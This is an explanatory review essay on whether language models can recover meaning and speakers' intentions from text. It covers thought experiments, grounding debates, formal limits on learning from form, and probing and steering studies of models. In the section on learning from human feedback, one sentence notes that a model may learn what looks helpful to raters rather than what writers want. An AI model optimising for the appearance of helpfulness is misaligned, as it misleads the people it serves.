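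A good answer about the bear does not refute the principle that form alone cannot teach meaning. Chatbots have had more than text to learn from, and Searle assumed perfect answers and still denied that there was any understanding. Bender and Koller acknowledged that highly accurate translation by systems trained on separate texts in each language would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they similarly said that such translation might not require understanding.

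A sceptic can say this about any task, but saying it makes the principle less important in practice. Bender and Koller originally held that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". If no test could reveal what the octopus lacks, A has no practical reason to prefer B's advice to the octopus's.

### Does the definition decide the matter in advance?

Sugawara and Tsugita remark that, under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, a system that deals only with form fails to understand by definition. Sahlgren and Carlsson accuse Bender and Koller of the "singleton fallacy", the assumption that understanding is a single thing. In one of their examples, somebody carrying a heavy load approaches a door, looks at you and calls out "Door!" If you point to it and reply "Yes, it is", you know the word and what it refers to, but you have missed what the speaker wants.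 Bender and Koller's definition is mainly about recognising what the speaker wants, and Sahlgren and Carlsson see no reason to treat that as the only real kind of understanding.

They add that, oddly, the definition implies that a simple scripted program that books restaurant tables would understand language better than a model that does nearly as well as people on reading tests, because the program can sort a caller's replies into a few intentions. This is less absurd than it sounds, since we could say that the program understands only a handful of utterances.

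Bender and Koller reply that any definition of meaning has to link words to something outside language, because people use language to convey intentions. Their kind of understanding is surely the right one to ask about for someone who needs a door opened. But their definition only specifies what a learner has to recover, and leaves open whether text contains enough evidence to recover it.

Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who had to explain the movements of the stars and planets without knowing what caused them. Many theories fitted their observations, including some with the Earth at the centre, and they chose between them partly by preferring simpler ones. The octopus could similarly look for the simplest account of life on the islands that would explain the messages. The comparison is imperfect because the astronomers could see the planets, whereas the octopus has only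 other people's descriptions. But it shows that a learner can sometimes find out about things it cannot reach.

### Could relations among words be enough?

Another reply is that meaning need not depend on anything outside language. Van Duijn and colleagues describe Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Text is full of such relations. For example, anyone who knows that a prime number is a whole number greater than 1, divisible only by 1 and itself, knows what "prime number" means, even though nobody has ever seen one.

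Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many different networks of relations would be coherent, so something else must determine which one fits our world. Direction words illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a learner knows only three things:

- left is the opposite of right;
- east is the opposite of west;
- if you face north, east is on your right.

If we swap "left" with "right" and "east" with "west" throughout, all three statements remain true, so the learner cannot tell which side is the left. More text would help, because it would include the fact that most people write with their right hand, which becomes false after the swap. But to use this information, the learner has to be able to identify people's hands.

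A learner that already knows how words relate to each other may need very little help to connect them to things. Van Duijn and colleagues and Coelho Mollo and Millière both discuss an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed the language model GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid of text characters. GPT-3 could then use direction words that the examples had not covered, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled the links between words and directions. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how directions relate to each other, and a few examples were enough to connect the words to the grid.

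The octopus might find a few such links for itself. Guerzhoy asks students whether it could recognise talk about tides, which it can feel. He also asks whether mathematical constants such as π could provide a link if the octopus shared no experiences with the islanders.

### What text carries from the world

People write about the world they live in, and patterns in their writing partly reflect patterns in that world. In an example from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), someone describing a hiking trip is likely to use words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together, because the things themselves occur together.

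A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. Models trained on images represent pictures in the same way. If both kinds of model reflect the same world, similarities among words should resemble similarities among pictures, and this resemblance might be enough to match words to pictures. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the learner knows three words and has three groups of unlabelled photographs.

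| Pair of words | Similarity in text | Pair of photo groups | Similarity in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.8 | 1 and 3 | 0.7 |
| dog, truck | 0.3 | 1 and 2 | 0.2 |
| cat, truck | 0.1 | 2 and 3 | 0.1 |

"Truck" is the word least similar to the other two, and group 2 is the photo group least similar to the other two, so group 2 probably shows trucks. "Dog" is closer to "truck" than "cat" is, and group 1 is closer to group 2 than group 3 is, so group 1 probably shows dogs. The learner can make these matches without having seen any captions.

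Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues did this with real models. With ten categories, there are 3,628,800 possible ways to match words to pictures. In a small trial that checked them all, up to 100% of the matches were correct. A more practical version correctly labelled 51.1% of the images in a standard collection with ten kinds of object, compared with 10% for guessing.

This result bears on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system has a lot of English text and photographs but nothing to connect them. They thought it would be unfair to ask this system how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because English text alone contains no information about which things in the world a speaker might be referring to. Schnaus and colleagues' system could not answer that question either, but it recovered part of the connection between text and images.

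Murphy and Brostow (2026) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, using information from one model to change how another described a photograph. For each word, they found the direction in a model's internal activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Using 1,446 words, excluding those they planned to test, they calculated a single rotation that roughly aligned a text-only model's directions with those of a model that also processes images. They then subtracted the text-only model's "dog" direction from its "elephant" direction, rotated the result, and added it to the image model's activations for a photograph of a dog. With this change, the image model described the photograph as showing an elephant.

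In some tests, the picture contained two dogs side by side, and Murphy and Brostow altered the activations for only one half. The model named the new object in that half alone in 92% of these tests. Three of the four language models they used had learned only from text.

The image model had been trained on pictures paired with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with image classifiers trained without any text, only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. The language models' directions still raised the score of the intended category, but the effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own direction. About two-thirds of that effect was shared with related categories. People had chosen the categories, so even these classifiers were not independent of human concepts.

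Researchers disagree about how closely such representations match. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) narrows this claim to agreement about which items are close neighbours, after correcting for chance matches. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that models agree more widely about which items are related, but much less about the exact distances between them.

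*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious, and that agreement would not by itself determine what a representation is about. Ramidi and Scharp make the related point that the word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist. Shared structure may therefore reflect the world as people experience and imagine it. This is a problem for anyone who wants models to discover the ultimate nature of reality, but less of a problem for a learner trying to work out what speakers mean, because speakers also talk about imaginary things.

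Most of this evidence concerns words for objects. The octopus could know what bears and sticks are and still not realise that A wants help. But text also contains evidence about intentions. Requests are often followed by help or a refusal, and novelists explain why their characters said something. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has argued that language models come to represent the intentions behind the texts they predict. Theorists have also tried to prove how much of a speaker's meaning any learner could recover from text.

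Bender and Koller could accept most of these findings, because they say that models learn a useful but incomplete "reflection" of meaning, including which words are similar. But the cross-modal results count against their stronger claim that form contains no information about what words refer to. The remaining dispute is whether a sufficiently detailed reflection would amount to knowing the meaning.

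### The vector grounding problem

Sceptics can reply that a vector is no more connected to the world than a Chinese character in Harnad's dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Internal representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
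| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in the conversation takes "dog" to mean |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding connect the word "dog" to something that must itself be about dogs, such as a mental image or a database entry, without explaining how that thing came to be about dogs. On this view, Harnad's own solution is incomplete, because linking symbols to sensory representations does not explain what makes those representations about anything.

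Coelho Mollo and Millière are nevertheless optimistic, because they think training, especially on human feedback, could give a model's internal states functions, much as evolution did for cells in the brain's visual system. Some of these cells respond to edges, and evolution selected them because they do. Detecting edges is therefore their function, so their responses can be mistaken. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is what matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

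*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models get around the problem of connecting words to the world instead of solving it. People have already made that connection by perceiving the world, acting in it and holding each other to what they say, and models use the result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly holds that training on text does not give models the socially situated relation to meaning that people have.

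People borrow knowledge in this way too, since most of us know about distant galaxies only from what others have said. Unlike a system trained only on text, we learned at least some of our words through our own senses, but that difference concerns how a system acquired its knowledge. A system could borrow everything it knows about bears and still infer correctly that A wants a weapon.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also set communicative intentions aside to focus on reference. Even if they are right that a model's internal states can be about dogs, the model may still be unable to work out what a speaker wants, which is what Bender and Koller mean by understanding.

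### Understanding as a useful attribution

Van Dijk and colleagues reject the idea that "real" understanding is a hidden fact that a system's behaviour may fail to reveal. They point out that if a fluent Chinese speaker replaced the person in the Chinese room, nobody outside would notice a difference. We cannot observe other people's understanding either, and we attribute it to them because this helps us predict what they will do. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore suggest asking when it is useful to adopt Dennett's intentional stance towards a language model.

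Searle would not be persuaded. He designed the Chinese room example to show that the same behaviour can have different causes. The person in the room knows that they do not understand Chinese, so there can be a difference that outsiders cannot detect.

Still, an attribution can be wrong even on van Dijk and colleagues' view, because the predictions that follow from it can fail. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was unlikely. We would expect a person who understood the cipher to be much less affected by how likely the sentence was. Models have also correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it. Newer models that reason step by step before answering are much better at ciphers, but they still do better when the answer is likely.

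Someone who believed that GPT-4 understood the cipher would therefore have made bad predictions about it, but might have predicted its answers to everyday questions quite well. So Sugawara and Tsugita recommend judging whether a system understands language under stated conditions and for a stated purpose. They treat test results as evidence of understanding, not as a definition of it. This approach is more useful than a single verdict to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, though it does not answer Searle's argument.

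### Learning from more than text

The leading models also learn from human feedback, tasks and images, so Bender and Koller's argument applies only to the part of the models' training that uses text alone.

Human feedback contains evidence about intentions. If someone asks for a short summary and a rater prefers the shorter of two replies, the choice provides some information about what the request was meant to achieve. Bender and Koller themselves thought that records of whether a conversation succeeded could help a system learn meaning. But a rater who did not write the request must guess what the writer wanted, so the model may learn what looks helpful to raters.

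A model that carries out tasks can observe the consequences of its words. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes a file and then finds that it can no longer open it. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model has read an enormous amount of Java code but has never seen any of it run, so it cannot work out what a program will do. A model that writes and runs programs does not have this limitation. However, Van Duijn and colleagues point out that most of the feedback reaches the model as text, and that it changes the model permanently only if developers use it for further training. They also know of no study that has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents meaning.

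Bender and Koller expected images to help by connecting words to how things look. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that images solve the grounding problem. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have far more information about the world than a language model, but it would still be learning from recordings of other people's experience. They argue that if text is too indirect to connect a system to the world, so are the recordings. They conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, although images may well make a model more capable.

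Developers now combine these kinds of training, so a chatbot's success with the bear request cannot show that text alone was enough. In 2023, Van Dijk and colleagues cited evidence that models acquire most of their abilities during pretraining, but developers had not yet begun training them extensively on tasks with checkable results. The clearest evidence about text alone comes from models with no other training, such as the text-only models that Murphy and Brostow used.

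## How much of a speaker's intention can be recovered from the text?

Bender and Koller relied mainly on thought experiments, and so did many of their critics. Other researchers have tried to prove things about an ideal learner, which has unlimited text and finds every pattern in it.

### Learning from assertions

Bender and Koller conceded that a model trained only on Java code might learn something from the tests programmers include. For example, a programmer might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Since programmers mostly assert what they expect to be true, such lines are evidence of what the code does. English has similar sentences, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns."

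Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far this kind of evidence could take a learner. They gave it more help than real text would:

1. The learner may pick any two expressions and any surrounding text, and ask whether the expressions have the same value there. The answer is always true. It may ask as many questions as it likes, provided that it eventually stops.
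2. It uses the answers to produce a representation of each expression, such as a number.
3. A second program receives two of these representations and some surrounding text. It cannot ask questions, and it must say whether the two expressions have the same value in that text.

The learner knows in advance which family the language belongs to, but not which language it is. It succeeds if the second program is always right.

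This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression it is studying, then represents the studied expression by the match's position in the list. Two expressions therefore get the same number exactly when they have the same value. The search always ends because the list includes the studied expression itself.

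The method fails when an expression's value can change with the context. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of tiny programming languages, each with a secret number that never appears in the text. Every program contains a finite number, n, and an expression, leq(), which is true if n is less than the secret number. The secret number can be infinite, in which case leq() is always true. The learner must determine in which programs leq() has the same value as "True".

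Suppose it asks about several programs, with n up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. The secret number could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. Both fit every answer so far, and they differ on the program in which n is 1,001. The same problem arises however large the numbers it asks about, so no finite set of questions is enough.

The proof requires infinitely many contexts and a learner that never makes a mistake. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a known maximum, the learner can halve the range with each question. About 20 questions will then find a secret number below a million. Contact with the world would probably not help the learner either, because someone who could run the programs would see only "true" or "false" for each n they tried, which is what the learner already gets. People who generalise from a finite number of cases have the same problem. Merrill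 and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) ran a related experiment with real networks. They invented a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". They trained a network with the same design as GPT-2 on hundreds of millions of lines such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". No line gave the value of a formula outright. A probe used the network's activations to predict whether two new formulas had the same value, and it was right at least 98.8% of the time.

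Wu and colleagues next changed the rules so that a "not" in one part of a formula could reverse the meaning of T or F in another part. The probe's accuracy fell to around 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Dependence on context made the meanings harder to learn from form, but the network still learned a good deal about them. A second network, trained to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next symbol, learned nothing about the meanings that the probe could detect under the new rules.

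### What truthful speakers give away

More encouragingly, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that if speakers try to be truthful and informative, as Grice proposed, the probabilities of texts can be used to work out which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat".

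In their simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Someone who has just said that John has at least two cats is then as likely to add that he has at least one as to repeat the first sentence, because anyone who believes the first also believes the second. If the second sentence did not follow, some speakers would believe only the first, and the second would be a less likely continuation. So a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when

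p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y. A language model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore contain the facts about entailment. A similar but longer equation holds for speakers who weigh information against effort, as in the rational speech act model.

Counting sentences in a real collection of text would be impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences of text to work on four-word sentences, which is roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on. They estimate that ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷, so a language model would have to generalise from far less.

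*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to GPT-2, Llama 2 and other models. On several standard collections, the models' probabilities separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, but sentences entailed by the previous one tended to be more likely, whereas the theory implied that they should be less likely. The theory had assumed that speakers always avoid redundancy, but people repeat themselves when they summarise and explain. In samples from books, news, reviews and other sources, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, while speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one in 10,000.

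So text contains evidence about meaning, but interpreting it correctly requires understanding why people write what they do, just as inferring people's goals from their actions requires assumptions about how they pursue those goals.

### The uncertainty that words leave

Entailment is a matter of conventional meaning. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask instead how often anybody could recover what a speaker meant on a particular occasion. They describe communication with three quantities:

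- M is the meaning the speaker intends.
- C is the context, which covers everything apart from the utterance itself, including who is speaking, what they can see and what they said earlier. Speaker and listener share it.
- U is the utterance, the words the speaker produces.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m), in units called bits. Two equally likely meanings give 1 bit of uncertainty, four give 2 bits and eight give 3. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once a reader knows the words, and H(M|U,C) is what remains once the reader knows the context as well. The difference between them is what only the context can supply, written I(M;C|U). Therefore

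H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U).

Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the listener can tell who they mean. In Cheng and Cotterell's example, two people have just had dinner, and one asks the other the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" Suppose the sentence by itself is equally likely to be about "you", "he", "she" or "they". H(M|U) is then 2 bits. The listener knows the question is about her, so H(M|U,C) is 0 and the context supplies both bits. Someone who reads only the sentence has to guess, and will be right 25% of the time.

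Cheng and Cotterell's first theorem extends this to any finite set of meanings. If p is the probability that a reader of the words alone identifies the right meaning, and |M| is the number of possible meanings, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1).

The uncertainty about whether the reader is right is H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Any reader must be wrong more often when the utterance leaves more uncertainty relative to the number of possible meanings. Because p appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. For the chewing gum, p = 0.25 gives 1 − (2 − 0.811) / 1.585, which is 0.25 again, as common sense suggests.

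The proof combines Fano's inequality, a standard result, with the fact that processing a message cannot add information to it. Nothing a model computes from the words can contain more information about the speaker's meaning than the words themselves. The ceiling is therefore the same for every model, regardless of its size or training.

### Testing the ceiling

Cheng and Cotterell began by inventing languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each named one meaning. The other five changed meaning with the context and gave no information about the meaning without it. The researchers then trained networks to guess the meaning from the symbol alone. Accuracy rose with the share of symbols that named a single meaning, but always stayed below the ceiling.

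Even the best possible reader cannot always reach the formula's ceiling. If speakers use plain names 60% of the time, that reader gets those right and one in ten of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 64%, compared with a ceiling of about 81%.

For a real language, Cheng and Cotterell used Chinese television subtitles from *Translating Pro-Drop Languages with Reconstruction Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2018). They selected the 904,996 lines with exactly one pronoun, counting dropped pronouns. The speaker had dropped the pronoun in 20.3% of these lines. Using a sample of 50,000 lines, Cheng and Cotterell tested six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Each model processed one line at a time, and a small network predicted from the model's activations which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant.

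The ceiling was about 0.93. A simple baseline, which uses the pronoun if the line contains one and otherwise guesses "I", scored 0.85, and the models did little better. These scores are high because four lines in five contain the pronoun. Subtracting those lines gives the baseline an accuracy of about 26% on the rest, where the ceiling is about 66%.

This is fairly good evidence that these models could learn little about a missing pronoun from a single line, but weaker evidence about where the limit lies. Cheng and Cotterell calculated the ceiling as if a line could take only thirteen forms, one for each pronoun and one for none, but the other words can help too. A line that asks a favour is probably about "you", so a reader who used the whole line might beat the 0.93 ceiling. Some of the models' errors may also be errors in the answer key, because Wang and colleagues identified the dropped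 pronouns automatically, by matching each line to its English translation. That method scored about 93% on a measure that penalises both missed pronouns and wrong ones. Cheng and Cotterell did not have the resources to test larger models, and acknowledge that those might come closer to the ceiling.

Their last experiment was about colours, which vary continuously, so an answer can only be more or less close. The data came from *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017), in which two people looked at the same three colour chips and one described a chip for the other to pick. Listeners picked correctly 97% of the time when the colours were very different and 83% when all three were similar. Speakers took the other chips into account, for example by calling a chip "the darker blue" or by using a different colour word for the same chip when the others changed.

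Cheng and Cotterell took 38,975 rounds in which the listener had succeeded and gave the models only the description. The models had to place the colour in a three-dimensional space with sides of length 1, and any answer within 0.2 of the correct point counted as correct. The ceiling was 0.70, and every model scored below it.

That ceiling is less secure than the one for pronouns. To turn the problem into a choice among a finite number of meanings, Cheng and Cotterell replace each colour with the nearest of a set of reference points. Their proof assumes that an answer close enough to count as correct always has the same nearest reference point as the true colour. This can fail near the boundary between two reference points. For example, if the reference points on a line are 0 and 2, the tolerance is 1 and the true value is 0.9, an answer of 1.2 is correct, but its nearest reference point is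 2 while the true value's is 0. Cheng and Cotterell also had to estimate the uncertainty with a classifier built on a model's own activations, and a better classifier might have given a lower estimate. The 0.70 is best treated as a rough figure.

### A limit on the evidence, for people as well

Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on text without its context learn "provably impoverished" representations of what speakers intend. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, about a reader who has one utterance and none of its context. It applies equally to a native speaker of Mandarin who sees only the written utterance. A model could know everything about how people use dropped pronouns and still interpret the chewing gum example correctly only 25% of the time.

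The theorem also gives no advantage to models trained on more than text. Three of the six models had learned from images, but they did not do meaningfully better than the others because their input did not include the scene. Bender and Koller's octopus, by contrast, has the whole conversation between the islands, and the dispute is about whether it can learn what the words are about. More training might help the octopus with that, but it cannot tell a reader who was at the dinner.

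### Putting the conversation into the prompt

Cheng and Cotterell's definition of context includes the earlier conversation, but their experiments withheld it. A chatbot normally receives it with each new message. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a speaker says in Chinese that the bread is very tasty and then asks, literally, "You baked?" The question doesn't say what the person baked, but the first sentence shows that it was the bread. The standard neural translation system that they set out to improve had both sentences and still mistranslated them as "The bread is delicious! Are you baked?"

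If T is the part of the context that is in the prompt and E is everything else, then

I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;E|U,T).

The reader now has the first term on the right and lacks only the second. Suppose the earlier conversation shows that the question about chewing gum concerns one absent friend, but not whether the friend is a man or a woman.

| What the reader has | Uncertainty left | Best possible chance of being right |
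|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 2 bits | 25% |
| The sentence and the earlier conversation | 1 bit | 50% |
| Both, and acquaintance with the friend | 0 bits | 100% |

A transcript leaves out what the speakers can see, what they know about each other and how they sound. "I really love this place!" may be sincere or sarcastic. *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information is lost when speech is reduced to text, using classifiers trained on either the recording or the transcript of single sentences. For 690 lines from television comedies, the recording removed 22% of the uncertainty about whether the speaker was being sarcastic, and the transcript only about 2%. The recording was also more than ten times as informative as the transcript about emotion, but only 2.4 times as informative about whether the sentence was a question,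 because English word order usually shows that.

These ratios probably exaggerate how much the voice adds. Yadavalli and colleagues point out that the transcript would have been more informative with the earlier sentences included. They also used versions of GPT-2 to process it, and a stronger model might have inferred more. Even with the recording, most of the uncertainty about sarcasm remained.

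People also choose their words to suit their audience. In the colour game, speakers used 1.7 words on average when the chips were easy to tell apart and 3.3 when all three were similar. The characters in the subtitles were talking to someone in the same room, but a person typing to a chatbot knows that it cannot see the room, and can write "Does Anna have any chewing gum?" Typed requests should therefore lose less of the intended meaning than the subtitles did, unless the writer forgets how little context the chatbot has.

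Cheng and Cotterell consider only a single one-way message. In a conversation, the reader can ask for whatever is missing. In the second row of the table, one yes-or-no question would supply it.

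## Do language models represent the intentions of the person writing?

A text can contain plenty of evidence about what its writer wants, but a model that learns by predicting the next word might not use it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that models do use it. People's beliefs and goals affect what they write, so a model that infers who is writing and why will make better predictions. Andreas made two claims:

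1. While predicting a text, language models sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of its author, and of other people it mentions.
2. These representations then affect what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what that person says.

Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a passage in which someone called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped in a vacuum chamber. When the passage described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration before, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect.

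### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas illustrated the argument with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe only the statements in set A, a third believe only those in set B, and the rest believe all the statements in both sets, including those that contradict each other. Each article is unsigned and lists statements that its single writer believes.

A reader can still use Bayes' rule, as an observer of actions would, to work out who probably wrote an article. The table assumes that the two sets are the same size and do not overlap, so an author who believes everything is equally likely to pick from either.

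| Statements so far | Author believes only A | Author believes only B | Author believes both | Chance that the next statement is from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| One from A | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Two from A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Five from A | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Two from A, then one from B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

A language model only has to predict the next statement, but it can do this best by keeping track of the author.

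Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each. The network then wrote its own articles, of which 31% were consistent with an author who believed only A and 33% with one who believed only B, close to the proportions among the real authors. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify an article's author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. No reader could do better under the assumptions in the table, because an author who believes everything will sometimes pick five statements in a row from the same set. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average for authors who believed only A, it wrote like one of them 89% of the time.

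Andreas says the network as a whole has no communicative intentions because it does not keep to one set of beliefs from one article to the next. It can only imitate an author who does. Likewise, a language model does not need stable goals of its own to represent a writer's goals, though it sometimes fails to represent them. In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 was given a story about someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and it continued the story by having the mother make it for them as a child.

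Real authors also do more than list what they believe. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and holding that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. But wanting to praise a product is a very simple intention, and reviewers usually express it in obvious words.

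### Reading a model's activations and changing them

Andreas's two claims need different kinds of evidence. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a piece of information from them, using texts for which researchers already know the answer. For a yes-or-no question, it calculates

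p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number into a probability.

In steering, researchers change a model's activations while it runs and see how this affects its output. They usually add a list of numbers v, called a direction, so that the activations h become h + αv, where α sets the strength. They can also replace activations with ones copied from the model's processing of a different text.

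A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, so changing the model's activations along the probe's direction may not change the output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared probing and steering for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that probes rely partly on directions that have little effect on the output. Restricting probes to directions with a larger effect improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and the probes still detected concepts almost as well.

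Steering results can also mislead, because a large enough push in any direction may change what a model writes. Researchers therefore compare them with the results of pushes of the same size in random directions.

### Does the sender want recognition or criticism?

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) applied both methods to the purpose of a message. Every message ended with the same kind of remark about something the sender had made, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the preceding sentence showed what the sender wanted. In one version, the sender was proud of the object and rarely shared their work, which suggests they wanted recognition. In the other, the sender asked for blunt criticism. Kwon used 60 objects and eight ways of expressing each purpose.

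The main model was Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. Kwon trained a probe on the model's activations just before it would start to reply, using seven of the phrasings, and tested it on the eighth. The probe's accuracy was 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48, no better than guessing. In a comparison where the wording revealed the purpose, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer Kwon tested. The gradual rise in the main experiment therefore suggests that the model infers the purpose as it processes the message.

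Kwon also tested versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B that had only been pretrained, and the probe scored 0.99 on both. This supports Andreas's view that learning to predict text is enough to produce such representations.

In a harder test, the sender did not say what they wanted. The object was either a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they wanted recognition, or something for their portfolio, which suggests they wanted criticism. The probe scored between 0.87 and 0.95 across six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts. It also did fairly well at telling whether someone describing a difficulty wanted sympathy or a solution, scoring between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 for word counts.

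The models' replies fitted the purpose less reliably. Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it did not offer feedback. Qwen2.5-3B's replies met this criterion for only 65% of the messages. When Kwon steered the model towards recognition at layer 30, the figure rose to 98%.

| Model | Purpose honoured without steering | Purpose honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
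| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Only the first three models showed a clear gap between what a probe could detect and how they replied. All six are small open models, and the paper has a single author, so the results need to be repeated on larger models and by other researchers. Kwon also probed a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, with 99% accuracy, but did not steer it. That model gave recognition in 78% of the cases where the writer wanted it.

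Even the three models with a gap responded differently depending on the sender's purpose. They offered feedback to roughly 35% to 43% of the senders who wanted recognition, compared with 68% to 80% of those who asked for criticism. Unrequested feedback is also not always a mistake, since Kwon accepts that a warm reader might sometimes offer a gentle suggestion.

### What did the steering change?

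According to Kwon, steering makes the model act on a purpose it already represents. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was fully accurate at layer 24. Steering at that layer had no clear effect, but steering at layer 28 raised the figure to 1.00. The model may therefore represent the purpose several layers before using it, though Kwon points out that the same gap could exist for information that models use properly.

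The comparison with random directions gives the explanation only modest support. Kwon used 24 messages and counted how many more replies contained feedback when the push was towards criticism than when it was towards recognition. With the learned direction, the difference was 14 replies in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. None of the 48 random directions matched this, but the largest differences they produced were 13 and 15. For sympathy and solutions, some random directions had a larger effect than the learned one.

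Steering towards recognition also suppressed feedback that senders had explicitly requested. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of these messages that received feedback fell from 0.77 to 0.07 in one and from 0.80 to 0.12 in the other. The direction might control only how much feedback a model gives. Kwon replies that the direction is almost perpendicular to the one that best predicts whether a reply will contain feedback. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because a direction that predicts a behaviour is often not the one that controls it. The experiment shows that the learned direction affects feedback, but not that it does so by changing the model's representation of what the sender wants.

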